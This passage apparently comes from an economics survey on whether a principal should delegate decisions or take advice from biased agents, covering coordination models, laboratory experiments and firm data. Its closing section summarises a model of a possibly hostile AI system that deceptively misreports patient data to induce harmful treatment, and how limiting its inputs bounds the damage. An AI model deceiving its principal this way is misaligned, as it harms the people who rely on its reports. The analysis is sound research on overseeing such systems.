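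The agent sets the prices, so he can keep the whole joint gain, and he makes the offer that maximises it. Which offer that is depends on both parties' stakes. At b = 0.35, he buys the right to decide if his stake is more than about 19 per cent of hers. If their stakes are equal, he buys it however large the bias is, because his favourite decision uses all the information and gives her a loss of b², while an unbiased decision by her would give him a loss at least as large.

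Side payments thus lead the principal to delegate at biases where she would otherwise keep authority. They raise the parties' combined payoff, but not necessarily the principal's. When the bias is small, the agent charges her a fee to make the decision. At b = 0.1 the fee is 0.0733, which brings her total loss to 0.0833, the same as if she had never consulted him. Foerster and Habermacher note that the agent's gain would go to her if she made the offers.

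The agent may even offer to limit his own discretion, because a cap that helps the principal more than it hurts him lets him charge a higher price or make a smaller side payment. When their stakes are equal, the best cap is 1, which is looser than the 1 − b she would choose for herself.

Foerster and Habermacher apply the model to multinational firms, where a subsidiary might give up part of its budget in return for control over a product. They assume that everyone knows how delegation would affect the rest of the firm. If a subsidiary could hide the harm to other parts of the firm, it would pay too little for control.

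### When the agent must carry out the decision

Payment is often also meant to make the agent work hard on the chosen project. Bester and Krähmer (2008), in *Delegation and incentives*, add a choice of project to the standard model of effort and pay, so the agent's effort depends on both his pay and the project. They find that the need to motivate effort makes the principal less likely to delegate, even though people work harder on projects they like. If the agent is protected from negative payments, she should never delegate.

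A simple example suggests why. Suppose head office and the manager both know what two projects are worth. If head office's favourite succeeds, head office earns £1 million. If the manager's favourite succeeds, head office earns £800,000 and the manager gets a personal benefit worth £100,000. He also receives a bonus if the project succeeds, and the chance of success is 10% for every £100,000 he would gain in bonus and personal benefit. With the best bonus for each project, head office expects to make £250,000 from its own favourite and £202,500 from his, after paying the bonus. If the same bonus applies to both projects, he will always choose his own favourite, so head office should keep the decision.

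If his personal benefit were £400,000, he would work so much harder on his favourite project that head office would expect £360,000 from it. But head office can get this result without delegating, by choosing that project itself. For any given bonus, it can choose the same project as the manager would, and sometimes a better one.

The example leaves out the manager's private information, which is the main reason to delegate in the standard model. It also involves a different kind of effort from the one in Aghion and Tirole's model, where authority encourages the agent to find good projects. Delegation may therefore be worthwhile if finding a project is the hard part, but less so if carrying it out is.

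### Paying to reduce the bias

The principal can spend money on bringing the agent's preferences closer to hers instead of paying him to act against them. She might train him, select a different agent or introduce internal controls.

How much she should spend on reducing the expert's bias depends on who decides. Suppose the bias b is 0.1 and each reduction of 0.01 costs 0.001. If she delegates, halving the bias costs 0.005 and reduces her loss from 0.0100 to 0.0025. Removing the other half would cost another 0.005 and save only 0.0025, so she should stop at 0.05. If she cannot delegate and must rely on unpaid advice, she should remove the bias completely, which costs 0.01 and saves 0.0308.

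Sometimes it is cheaper for her to change the source of the bias. In Ottaviani's model of financial advice, the adviser's bias equals his total commission rate divided by the weight he places on the client's interests. A commission of 2 per cent and a weight of 0.2 give a bias of 0.1, so he wants her to invest an extra tenth of her wealth in the product. A flat fee doesn't affect the bias, so if he passes the commission on to her and charges a flat fee instead, the bias disappears.

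Ozbek (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion under Bias Management*, studies a principal who can pay both to inform the agent and to shift his preferences towards hers. The agent has only two options and no private information, since the principal chooses what evidence he sees. She should spend either nothing on his bias or just enough to change his decision. Suppose a timid manager accepts a project only if it has at least a 70 per cent chance of success, while head office would accept at 50 per cent. If the evidence puts the chance at 80 per cent, head office should spend nothing, because he will accept anyway. If it puts the chance at 60 per cent, head office should either lower his threshold to 60 per cent or leave it alone, depending on the cost. Lowering it further would not change his decision. In the standard model the decision can take any value, so even a small reduction in bias improves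 it.

Ozbek also proves that the principal does at least as well by waiting for the evidence before she spends money to counter the bias, because she can then spend only when it will change the decision. This favours controls she can apply case by case, such as an additional review, over training, which she usually has to pay for in advance.

Paying to control the agent's bias can either replace spending on information or make that spending more worthwhile. If controls are cheap and work in most cases, the principal needs less detailed evidence to get the decision she wants. But if the agent would otherwise ignore evidence that should change his decision, controls make that evidence more valuable, and she may want to buy more of it.

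## Several informed agents who must coordinate

In most of the earlier examples, head office consulted one division manager about one budget. With two divisions, each manager knows only his own market, and the firm also gains if their decisions match. A carmaker with a European and an American division sells more cars if each division designs for local tastes, but saves money if the two designs share parts.

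Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008), in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, model the conflict between adaptation (fitting a decision to local conditions) and coordination (keeping the decisions close together). They compare centralisation, where two managers advise head office and it makes both decisions, with decentralisation, where the managers talk to each other and then each makes his own decision. In both cases, the communication is cheap talk, and head office can commit only to who decides.

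### The two-division model

The profit of division 1 is

π₁ = K₁ − (d₁ − θ₁)² − κ(d₁ − d₂)²,

where K₁ is the most it can earn, d₁ and d₂ are the two decisions, and θ₁ is its local condition, which only its manager knows. The first squared term is the loss from a poor local fit and the second is the loss from a mismatch between the divisions. The number κ measures how much matching matters relative to fit. Division 2's profit has the same form. The two local conditions are independent, and each is equally likely to take any value in a range centred on zero.

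Manager 1 maximises λπ₁ + (1 − λ)π₂, and manager 2 does the same with the divisions reversed. At λ = 1/2 a manager cares equally about both divisions, as head office does, and at λ = 1 he cares only about his own.

The disagreement here depends on the state, whereas the standard model has a constant bias. A manager whose local condition is zero, the average, has no reason to mislead anyone, but one with an extreme condition wants both decisions moved further towards it. Managers' messages again reveal only which interval the state falls in, but the intervals are extremely narrow near zero and widen towards both ends of the range.

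### Talking to head office and talking to each other

A manager exaggerates to head office because it will compromise between the two divisions more than he would like. He also exaggerates to the other manager, hoping that his colleague will move further towards him. Head office weighs both divisions equally, so its preferences are closer to each manager's than the managers' are to each other. The managers therefore tell head office more than they tell each other. With κ = 1 and λ = 0.9, a manager would like head office to think that his local condition is 42 per cent further from the average than it is, and the other manager to think that it is 139 per cent further.

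When the need to coordinate is greater, head office compromises more and pays less attention to each division's own condition, so the managers exaggerate more when they report to it. When the managers decide for themselves, a greater need to coordinate makes each more willing to adjust to what he expects the other to do, so the other has less reason to exaggerate. As κ grows, the 42 per cent figure rises and the 139 per cent figure falls, and both approach 80 per cent.

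The next table shows how much of the variance in local conditions each conversation fails to convey. It also shows the firm's avoidable loss, which is how much more it loses than it would with a fully informed head office. The variances of the two local conditions add up to 1.

| Weight on own division, λ | Need to coordinate, κ | Variance lost in talk to head office | Variance lost in talk between managers | Avoidable loss if head office decides | Avoidable loss if managers decide |
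|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.9% | 8.9% | 0.0079 | 0.0030 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 3.6% | 6.4% | 0.0214 | 0.0196 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4.7% | 5.6% | 0.0249 | 0.0246 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.4% | 21.2% | 0.0207 | 0.0121 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 9.0% | 16.3% | 0.0539 | 0.0784 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 11.6% | 14.0% | 0.0616 | 0.0784 |

Decentralisation does better in four of the six rows, although head office hears more. A manager who makes the decision knows his own market exactly, so poor communication only makes it harder for him to match the other division. In the second row, when the managers decide, the loss from mismatch rises from 0.077 to 0.118, but the loss from poor local fit falls from 0.344 to 0.302.

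### When separate decisions win

Alonso and colleagues prove that decentralisation can be better than centralisation no matter how important coordination is. If λ is above 1/2 but below 17/28, or about 0.607, decentralisation is better however large κ is. When λ is 17/28, a manager values a pound earned by his own division as much as £1.55 earned by the other. Decentralisation is also better for any λ if κ is below about 0.193. When κ is above 0.193, centralisation is better if the managers are biased enough towards their own divisions. At κ = 1, for example, it is better once λ exceeds about 0.66.

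When the managers' bias is small, they decide almost as head office would with the same information, so the comparison between centralisation and delegation depends mainly on the information lost in communication. That loss does more harm under centralisation, because head office can adapt to local conditions only by relying on the managers' reports.

The advantage of decentralisation is very small, however, when coordination matters most. At λ = 0.6 and κ = 4, it reduces the avoidable loss by only about 1 per cent, and the two arrangements become equally good as κ grows without limit. The theorem therefore gives a firm that greatly needs coordination little reason to decentralise, though it shows that such a firm need not centralise.

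The result also depends on the model being symmetric. If one manager decides first and the other sees his decision, the first fits his decision more closely to his local conditions, because he knows that the second will have to adjust. Centralisation then does better, whatever the managers' bias, once coordination is important enough. The same is true if the divisions differ in size or in their need for coordination. But for any need to coordinate, decentralisation still does better if the managers' bias is small enough and the divisions do not differ too much in size.

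The same three economists later found that centralisation can be better even when the managers have almost no conflict of interest. In *Organizing to Adapt and Compete* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2015), which deals with production decisions, a centralised firm can adapt better to local information even though the local managers know more. In that case, tougher competition can favour centralisation because it makes adaptation more important.

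Alonso and colleagues suggest that decentralised firms need to balance managers' incentives between their own division's profit and the whole company's, and offer General Motors as an example. Before 1918 its division managers received a share of their own division's profits, whatever the company earned. Alfred Sloan, its long-time president, later gave the divisions great autonomy, but he set up committees where their managers could exchange information and a bonus plan that rewarded contributions to the whole company's profit. The exploration division of British Petroleum made similar changes after splitting into almost 50 business units in the early 1990s. Alonso and colleagues describe this evidence as informal, and they knew of no statistical study that tested their predictions.

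### Unequal divisions

If one division needs coordination much more than the other, a firm may do best to split authority unevenly. In *Governing Adaptation*, Rantakari (2008) studies a similar model in which the divisions differ. In the main analysis, each manager cares only about his own division. Rantakari adds two arrangements to the comparison. Under partial centralisation, head office makes the decision for one division and the other division's manager still makes his own. Under directional authority, one manager makes both decisions.

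A manager with little need for coordination has a strong position because he can follow his local conditions and leave the other manager to adjust. Suppose division 1 puts a weight of 0.2 on matching the other division's decision and 0.8 on local fit, and division 2 does the reverse. Division 2 is four times as large, so local fit is worth the same to the firm in both. If both managers knew both local conditions, division 1's decision would give 95 per cent of the weight to its own condition, and division 2's would give only 24 per cent to its own. Head office would give 55 per cent to the division's own condition in each decision. The managers' decisions would make the firm's loss 65 per cent higher than the lowest possible.

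If head office takes over division 1 and leaves division 2 to its manager, the weights become 54 and 57 per cent, and the loss is only 0.1 per cent above the lowest possible. These figures leave out the information lost when the managers communicate, but they show why Rantakari finds that the firm should centralise the less dependent division in such cases. Head office only has to stop one manager from exploiting his position, and can leave the other decision to the manager who knows the local market.

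The answer changes if the dependent division also has little to gain from local fit. The less dependent manager should then keep his own decision, and the firm should give the dependent division's decision either to head office or to him. Any manager who makes both decisions will set them equal, so the firm gets coordination even from a manager who cares less about it. It should therefore choose the manager whose local conditions matter more.

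Rantakari also finds that a manager who decides for himself may prefer not to listen to his colleague, because if he stays uninformed, he is committed to not adjusting to his colleague. Talk between managers can therefore break down when coordination matters much more to the speaker than to the listener. This makes decentralisation less reliable, even where it would in theory do about as well as centralisation.

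IBM's history broadly fits the model. IBM gave its small personal computer division considerable autonomy in 1980, when the division's market was volatile and overlapped little with IBM's main business. It took back central control in 1985, after the division had grown and begun to threaten mainframe sales. Rantakari considers this a mistake in hindsight, but defensible given what IBM expected at the time. He also cites three statistical studies which find that firms decentralise less when their units depend more on each other, but none examines unequal dependence in detail.

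### Making one agent's limits depend on the other's report

A principal with more power to commit can let each agent choose within limits that depend on what the other reports. Gan, Hu and Weng (2022), in *Optimal Contingent Delegation*, work out the best limits of this kind. In their model, each agent cares only about how well his own decision fits his local conditions, while the principal also wants the two decisions to match. No agent can gain by lying, because his report affects only the other agent's options.

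Suppose each local condition is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the principal's loss is

(d₁ − θ₁)² + (d₂ − θ₂)² + (d₁ − d₂)².

If manager 2 reports 0.5, manager 1 may choose anything between 0.33 and 0.67. If manager 2 reports 0.9, manager 1's limits rise to 0.40 and 0.93. The lower limit would rise further if manager 2 were sure to choose 0.9. But if division 1's condition is low, manager 1's report keeps manager 2 from choosing above 0.6, so manager 1 does not have to choose as high a number to stay close to manager 2's choice.

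With these limits, the principal's expected loss is 0.071. If she gave both managers the same fixed limits, the best range would be 0.33 to 0.67 and her loss would be 0.093. With full delegation, her loss would be 0.167. A principal who knew both conditions would still lose 0.056, because she could not achieve a perfect fit and a perfect match at the same time.

Gan and colleagues show that both divisions should get less discretion when coordination becomes more important. If one division becomes more important to the principal, it should get more discretion and the other less. The principal must keep to these limits after hearing both reports, whereas head office in Alonso and colleagues' model cannot make that commitment. Managers who also cared about coordination might behave differently, since each would have a reason to influence the other's options.

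### Choosing which agent should decide

Sometimes several people each hold part of the information needed for one decision. For a product launch, one manager may know the market and another the production costs. Arve and Honryo (2025), in *Delegation in Teams*, ask which of the informed agents should decide. In their model, the best decision for the principal is the sum of what the agents know, and each agent prefers a decision that differs from hers by his own bias. Whoever has the authority to decide asks the others for advice before deciding.

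If the principal delegates to one of two agents with equally important information, she should choose the less biased one. How much one agent tells the other depends only on the difference between their biases, so communication is the same whichever of them decides. If the agents' biases are equally large but opposite, she should choose the one with more information, because the agent who decides uses everything he knows.

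A second agent can make delegation worthwhile. Suppose each agent knows a fact with a range of 1. With a single agent whose bias is 0.3, the principal should keep the decision, as in the standard model. If we add a second agent with a bias of 0.35, neither agent can tell her anything credible, and she loses 0.167 if she keeps the decision. But the two agents almost agree with each other, so she loses only 0.106 if she lets the first decide after consulting the second.

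If there are three or more agents, the least biased one may not be the best one to delegate to. Suppose the biases are 0.02, 0.10 and 0.12. The principal loses 0.073 if she keeps the decision, 0.058 if she delegates to the first agent, and 0.043 if she delegates to the second, who can learn much more from the third than the first agent can.

When two agents have opposite biases of the same size, the ranking can change more than once as the biases grow. She should keep the decision if both biases are 0.1, delegate if they are 0.25, and keep it again if they are 0.3. (One of Arve and Honryo's own examples of such a reversal, with biases of a twelfth of the range, is a tie under their formulas.)

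Delegating one decision can also improve the advice a principal gets about another. *Authority and Specialization under Informational Interdependence* (Habermacher, 2022) studies a firm designing two products for which the same facts matter. Suppose a manager agrees with head office about the second product but wants the first to be more ambitious. If head office designs both, he may overstate demand to influence the first. If someone else designs the first, he no longer has that reason to mislead head office, so head office learns more about the second. But if his biases on the two products offset each other, so that any lie would help him on one and hurt him on the other, head office may do better to keep both decisions.

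### A laboratory test

Brandts and Cooper (2025), in *Managerial Leadership, Truth-Telling, and Efficient Coordination*, tested central and delegated control in groups of a manager and two agents who played the same game repeatedly. Both agents gained by coordinating on the same action, but they always preferred different ones. The action that maximised the group's total payoff depended on the state, which the agents knew but the manager did not.

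The group also had a safe outcome, in which the actions were the same in every state and both agents received equal payoffs. The manager could impose it without knowing the state. According to the theory, she could do no better when she chose the actions, because she would learn nothing from the agents' messages.

Brandts and Cooper varied who chose the actions and how the group could communicate. Some groups could send only preset messages, while others could chat freely.

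| Who chose the actions | No messages | Set messages | Free chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agents | Worse than the safe outcome | Worse | No better |
| The agents, with advice from the manager | Not tested | Worse | No better |
| The manager, after hearing from the agents | Not tested | No better | Better, with about half of the possible gain |

Groups did better than the safe outcome only when the manager decided and all three members could chat freely. When the agents decided after a free chat, they coordinated, but often on the safe outcome because it was easy to agree on. Advice from the manager led them to the best outcome more often, but also to more failures to coordinate.

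Managerial control worked with free chat because the agents almost never lied, even when they could have gained by lying. With set messages they lied more often, especially when they had more to gain. Repeated play within the same group cannot explain the difference, since the groups with set messages also played repeatedly. Brandts and Cooper then gave other groups a richer list of messages that imitated several features of chat. This reduced lying by less than half as much as free chat did and did not improve the groups' results. Brandts and Cooper do not know what about free chat makes people honest.

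The finding weakens the theory's case for decentralisation, which depends on managers misleading head office. If everyone in Alonso and colleagues' model communicated honestly, head office would make the best possible decisions, while managers deciding separately would still favour their own divisions. Even partial honesty can make centralisation the better choice. At λ = 0.6 and κ = 1, decentralisation is slightly better in theory, but centralisation becomes better if honesty removes more than about 43 per cent of the information loss in both conversations. Brandts and Cooper similarly suggest that theories may underestimate the benefits of centralisation.

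Their experiment does not directly test the ranking in Alonso and colleagues' model, because agents who decided for themselves in the laboratory had several stable ways to coordinate and had to settle on one. Managers in the model never face that problem, since their beliefs after talking determine their decisions. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against the assumption that people lie whenever they gain from it than against any particular threshold for λ or κ.

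## How people choose between advice and delegation

In several laboratory experiments, many principals kept the right to decide even when, according to equilibrium theory, they would have earned more by delegating. They may have expected more honest advice than the theory predicts, or they may have valued control for its own sake. Principals who keep control only because they like it earn less as a result, but keeping it may be the right choice for those who expect useful advice.

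### Two games with opposite predictions

In *Authority and communication in the laboratory*, Lai and Lim (2012) ran two games in which an uninformed principal either fully delegated the decision to an informed agent or kept it and heard cheap talk from the agent. In the first game, delegation led to a worse outcome than advice, even if the advice carried no information. Principals almost always kept the decision, and the agents told them the truth.

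In the second game, advice could not carry any information in equilibrium, and delegating was better than relying on uninformative advice. Significantly more principals delegated than asked for advice. But some still kept the decision, and some agents told them something useful.

Lai and Lim explain this with a level-k model, in which people reason only a few steps ahead. An agent at the lowest level might tell the truth. A principal one step above him believes him, an agent one step above her exploits that belief, and so on. A principal who thinks her agent stops early in this chain expects to learn something, so she keeps the decision. Such principals were partly right in the experiment, because agents did reveal information. Keeping the decision was therefore less of a mistake than the equilibrium prediction suggests.

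The two games differed in both payoffs and available actions, so it is hard to say which difference changed the principals' behaviour. Principals also could not delegate within limits.

### A conflict that only sometimes arises

*Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) kept the payoffs fixed and varied only how likely the principal and the agent were to disagree. It also let the principal restrict the agent's options. The agent knows which of four states has occurred, and either the principal or the agent must choose project A, B or C. Each cell in the next table shows the principal's payoff in points, followed by the agent's.

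| State | Probability | Project A | Project B | Project C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | q/3 | 80, 80 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 2 | q/3 | 0, 0 | 100, 100 | 0, 0 |
| 3 | q/3 | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 100, 100 |
| 4 | 1 − q | 120, 10 | 80, 80 | 10, 120 |

The two parties agree completely in the first three states. In state 4, she wants A, he wants C, and B is a compromise. The probability that they agree is q. In the standard model, by contrast, the agent always wants slightly more than the principal.

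An agent with full freedom takes C in state 4 and leaves the principal with 10 points. If she forbids C, he takes B instead and she gets 80, but they both lose 90 points in state 3. She should therefore allow all three projects if q is above 0.70, forbid C if q is between about 0.52 and 0.70, and allow only A if q is lower. The experiment used q values of 0.75, 0.6 and 0.4, one in each range. The next table gives the principal's expected payoff, calculated from the paper's formulas.

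| Probability of agreement, q | Agent may choose any project | Agent may choose A or B | Only A allowed | Advice, no random choices | Advice, with random choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 72.5 | 67.5 | 50.0 | 67.5 | 74.1 |
| 0.60 | 60.0 | 70.0 | 64.0 | 70.0 | 75.3 |
| 0.40 | 43.3 | 73.3 | 82.7 | 82.7 | No such equilibrium |

If nobody randomises, delegation is never worse for the principal than advice. At q = 0.75 it is strictly better, because it commits her to accepting the agent's choice. Suppose the agent, when giving advice, said "3" in both state 3 and state 4. The two states would then be equally likely, so the principal would expect 60 points from A and 55 from C, and would choose A. The agent foresees this and says "2" in both states to get B. Full delegation lets him choose C in state 3, and on average the principal's gain there outweighs her loss in state 4.

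### Why random choices favour advice

Advice does better than any form of delegation in an equilibrium where both parties sometimes choose at random. At q = 0.6, the agent tells the truth in the first three states. In state 4 he says "2" with probability 6/11 and "3" with probability 5/11. The principal follows the messages "1" and "2". When she hears "3", she chooses C with probability 7/11 and A with probability 4/11.

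Neither the agent nor the principal has a reason to change strategy. In state 4, the agent gets 80 points for certain if he says "2", and 80 on average if he says "3", from a gamble between 120 and 10. When the principal hears "3", she thinks state 3 is slightly more likely than state 4, and she expects about 57 points from either A or C.

Compared with delegation that forbids C, this arrangement gives the principal 64 points on average in state 3 instead of 10, because she usually chooses the project they both want. In state 4 she gets 66 instead of 80. Weighted by the probabilities of the two states, the gain is about 11 points and the loss about 5. Because she might answer "3" with A, the agent accepts the compromise more than half the time, but C is still available when it suits both of them.

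An agent who decides for himself never creates this kind of uncertainty, because he knows the state and has a clear favourite. The principal doesn't have to promise to randomise, as she would with a random veto, because she is indifferent between A and C when she chooses.

### What the subjects did

The experiment had 466 subjects at the University of Amsterdam, 230 in a first wave in 2014 and 236 in a second. They played 20 rounds of advice and 20 rounds of delegation with changing partners, then 20 rounds in which the principal first chose between the two. In the table, the figures for restrictions and admissions come from the last ten rounds of imposed delegation and of imposed advice, and the share who kept the decision comes from the first ten rounds of free choice. The payoff gains come from the rounds in which the experimenters imposed the arrangement.

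| | q = 0.75 | q = 0.6 | q = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principals allowing all three projects | 66% | 14% | 13% |
| Principals allowing two projects | 29% | 64% | 45% |
| Principals allowing one project | 5% | 23% | 42% |
| Agents who did not hide the conflict in state 4 | 2% | 7% | 12% |
| Principals keeping the decision when free to choose | 63% | 65% | 71% |
| Principal's gain from advice over always choosing A | 23.0 | 9.6 | −3.5 |
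| Principal's gain from delegation over always choosing A | 21.2 | 0.9 | −9.5 |

Principals gave agents less freedom as disagreement became more likely, as the theory predicts, but they still gave them too much at q = 0.4. More than half allowed two or three projects when they should have allowed only A. If agents were purely self-interested, principals would earn about 9 points less with the restrictions they chose than by always choosing A, which is nearly all of their loss.

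Agents mostly followed their own interests. When they had full freedom in state 4, they chose C in at least three quarters of cases and the compromise in most of the rest. In state 3, an agent limited to A and B could punish the principal for restricting him by choosing A, which slightly reduced his own payoff, but agents did so in at most 10 per cent of cases.

When the principal asked for advice, agents told the truth in 92 to 99 per cent of cases in the states where interests agreed. In state 4 they nearly always hid the conflict. They said "3" or recommended C in 54 per cent of cases at q = 0.75 and 31 per cent at q = 0.6. The random equilibrium also predicts a fall, but from 91 to 45 per cent. Principals were warier than it predicts, answering such messages with C in 50 per cent of cases at q = 0.75 and 35 per cent at q = 0.6, against a predicted 64 per cent.

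In theory, advice should carry no information at q = 0.4, yet agents were honest whenever they agreed with the principal. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof suggest that a few credulous principals could produce this. Suppose that one principal in five believes whatever she hears and the rest always choose A. An agent in state 2 then expects 20 points from telling the truth and none from saying "1", so even a purely selfish agent should be honest. But principals did not profit from this honesty, because state 4 was so common that always choosing A would have earned them more than listening did.

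Honesty as a personal trait seems to matter less. In a separate game where lying always paid, 34 per cent of the agents never lied, but these agents were hardly more honest than others about state 4 in the main game. The correlation between the two measures was only 0.10, and the corresponding correlation for principals' credulity was 0.11. The form of the message may have a larger effect. At q = 0.6, agents who could only make statements about the state were open about the conflict in 15.7 per cent of cases, compared with 2.5 per cent for agents who could only recommend a project or decline to recommend one.

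### Choosing between the two

When principals could choose, about two thirds kept the decision and asked for advice. The share who delegated fell from 37 per cent at q = 0.75 to 29 per cent at q = 0.4, but the difference was not statistically significant. Principals who delegated imposed restrictions more often as q fell. Delegation without restrictions dropped from 29 per cent of all cases at q = 0.75 to 3 per cent at q = 0.6 and 1 per cent at q = 0.4.

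In the last ten rounds of the second wave, principals could delegate only by giving the agent full freedom. The share who delegated fell to 15 per cent at q = 0.6, from 35 per cent when they could also set limits, and to 6 per cent at q = 0.4, from 29 per cent. Some of the reluctance to delegate in experiments with an all-or-nothing choice may therefore be reluctance to delegate without limits.

Most of these principals had no reason to regret keeping the decision. At q = 0.6, they had earned almost 9 points more per round with advice than with delegation, and at the other two values the difference was not statistically significant. Those who had earned relatively more from delegation in the earlier rounds were also more likely to delegate later. These choices can be explained without assuming that principals prefer to keep control for its own sake.

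The comparison between the highest and lowest q is less reliable than the others. All the data for q = 0.75 come from the first wave and all the data for q = 0.4 come from the second, and the messages agents could send differed between the waves. Comparisons within each wave mostly show effects in the same direction. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof did not register their hypotheses in advance.

### Keeping control at a price

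In *The Lure of Authority*, Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013) found a reluctance to delegate that is harder to attribute to good advice. Their experiment had 504 subjects and followed Aghion and Tirole's model, in which both parties have to work to become informed. The projects were 35 face-down cards. One was the principal's favourite, one was the agent's, and the rest were worthless. Each party chose a probability of seeing all the cards and paid more for a higher probability. The party without authority could recommend a card.

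In the experiment, each party's favourite option was worth 40 points to it, and a safe option was worth 10. In two of the four treatments, the agent's favourite was worth 35 points to the principal, so principals should have delegated, but they did so only about 40 per cent of the time. Pessimism about the agents' effort does not explain this, because delegation would have been the better choice in the clear majority of cases given the effort the principals expected.

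In theory, a principal who mistakenly kept authority lost little. She could expect 23.3 points in both treatments, while delegation would have given her 24.0 in the first and 25.6 in the second, so she gave up 3 per cent and 9 per cent respectively. Fehr and colleagues report that the actual difference in the first treatment was much larger than predicted.

Differences in effort are a likely reason. People with authority worked harder than predicted, while between 30 and 50 per cent of those without it, depending on the treatment, made no effort. If an agent makes no effort when he lacks authority, the principal's best response is to work harder herself, and her expected payoff from keeping authority falls from 23.3 to 19.0, about a fifth less than she could expect from delegating.

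The principals seem to have disliked being overruled. This happens when a principal delegates, then learns the cards herself and sees the agent choose his favourite project over hers. Principals who had been overruled were significantly less likely to delegate in the next round. It should have made no difference to their decision, because their payoff was the same as if they had learned nothing. In another treatment, principals who delegated could never learn the cards, so they could not be overruled. They delegated more often, although delegation was less profitable there. Fehr and colleagues suggest that people fear regret, since an overruled principal knows she could have had her favourite project if she had kept control.

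### Measuring the value of control

When researchers infer a preference for control from choices they can't otherwise explain, the cause might instead be caution about risk or a mistaken view of the agent. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) uses a method designed to exclude such explanations. Each principal stated the minimum effort she would require from the agent to let him decide. At that effort, she was indifferent between keeping the decision and delegating it, and each option was a gamble with known probabilities and payoffs.

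Each subject later priced the same two gambles when they no longer involved any authority. If only money mattered to her, the two prices should be equal. If she valued control, she would have given it up only for a better gamble, so she should price the delegation gamble higher. On average, subjects priced it about 17 per cent higher, and the large majority valued control in this sense. Because each person priced both gambles, her attitude to risk cannot account for the difference.

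Why people value control is less clear. *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020), an experimental study in France and Japan, distinguished between desires for power, independence from others and self-reliance. Subjects in both countries valued control, but self-reliance was the only significant motive. This is somewhat at odds with the dislike of being overruled, which one would expect to appear as a desire for independence.

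A taste for control matters most when the bias is small, because advice and delegation then give the principal similar losses. Suppose that in the uniform-quadratic model a principal values keeping the decision as much as a 0.005 reduction in her loss. With a bias of b = 0.1, delegation would reduce her loss by 0.0208, so she still delegates. With b = 0.01, it would reduce her loss by only 0.0032, so she keeps the decision.

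### Evidence from firms

In *The Organization of Firms Across Countries*, Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen (2012) collected data on how much authority plant managers had over investment, hiring, products and sales in almost 4,000 firms in the United States, Europe and Asia. Firms with headquarters in regions where people trust each other more gave their plant managers more authority. Multinationals also gave a subsidiary more freedom when people in the parent company's country trusted people from the subsidiary's country more, even after allowing for the general level of trust where the subsidiary operated.

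The link between trust and delegation agrees with the theory if trust means that head office expects less bias. But trust could also mean that plant managers believe head office will not overrule them, which makes informal delegation easier to sustain. Either would lead to more delegation, and the survey cannot distinguish between them.

A loan officer who meets a borrower forms impressions that are hard to prove to others. Liberti and Mian (2009), in *Estimating the Effect of Hierarchies on Information Use*, found that lending decisions relied less on the officer's subjective assessments and more on objective data, such as financial figures, when the person approving the loan ranked further above the officer who had gathered the information.

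*How Organizational Hierarchy Affects Information Production* (Skrastins and Vig, 2019) studied a reorganisation of roughly 2,000 branches of an Indian bank. Branches that became more hierarchical lent less, wrote more standardised contracts and had worse loan performance, which seems to reflect a loss of information. Hierarchy did better in places with a lot of corruption, apparently because it reduced the loss of control.

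Neither study shows that officers sent vaguer messages because their interests differed from the bank's. An officer with less authority may have gathered less information, as Aghion and Tirole's model predicts, or he may have had no way to put his impressions in writing. These explanations call for different remedies, and lending records alone can't distinguish them.

Data from firms also rarely include a measure of bias, and Harris and Raviv's model implies that a manager's authority is a poor indicator of it. Firms choose their own arrangements, so those that delegate may differ in many ways from those that do not. A reorganisation helps with this problem only if it affects branches for reasons unrelated to the quality of their loans. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the conflict of interest and can have the same people play under both arrangements.

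### How much honesty it takes

Laboratory and field evidence supports the theory that people give an agent less discretion when they expect more conflict. The evidence is much weaker for the claim that a principal should delegate to a slightly biased expert instead of asking him for advice. The firm data do not show how well advice would have worked where a firm delegated, and none of the experiments here combines a small, constant bias with a continuous scale of decisions.

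Experiments closer to the standard model, such as Cai and Wang's from 2006, cited by Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, typically find that advice conveys more information than theory predicts. In the uniform-quadratic model, this extra honesty would have to remove 97 per cent of the predicted loss from advice for advice to do as well as full delegation when the bias b is 0.01, 68 per cent when it is 0.1 and 34 per cent when it is 0.2. The honesty people ordinarily show could therefore easily make advice better than delegation when the bias is moderate, but when the bias is very small, advice would have to be almost perfect.

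## Formal models of delegating to an AI system

In the standard model, the principal knows how far the agent's aims differ from hers. Someone considering relying on an AI system may not know the system's aims, so the models in this section mostly drop the assumption of a small, known bias. In some, the system may be hostile or is rewarded for every task it receives. In others, the biased party is a human who works alongside the system.

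### A system that may be hostile

*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) considers an AI system whose aims are either identical to the principal's or exactly opposed to them. She cannot tell which. She keeps the final decision, and her only control over the system is choosing what it sees.

In their example, a risky treatment helps 40 per cent of patients. Treating a patient who needs it is worth 1, treating one who does not is worth −1, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. Without the system, the principal treats nobody and gets 0, because fewer than half the patients would benefit. If she uses the system, she shows it an attribute that splits the patients into groups of 40 and 60 per cent, and asks what share of each group needs treatment. She treats a group if the reported share is at least half.

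In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment. A friendly system reports this, and she gains an average of 0.4 per patient. A hostile system with the same facts reports that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and that two thirds of the larger group do. Two thirds of 60 per cent is 40 per cent, so the report matches the total she already knows. She treats the whole larger group, none of whom need it, and loses an average of 0.6 per patient.

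She can limit the damage by showing the system an attribute that picks out only a rare group. To get a group treated, a hostile system has to claim that at least half of it needs treatment. If the attribute picks out just under 20 per cent of patients, half of the remaining group is more than 40 per cent of all patients. She knows that only 40 per cent need treatment, so the system cannot make that claim about the larger group and can mislead her only about the small one.

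| Share of patients picked out | Payoff if the system is friendly | Payoff if it is hostile | Best choice if the chance of hostility is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | +0.4 | −0.6 | below 1/3 |
| Just under 20% | +0.2 | −0.2 | between 1/3 and 1/2 |
| None | 0 | 0 | above 1/2 |

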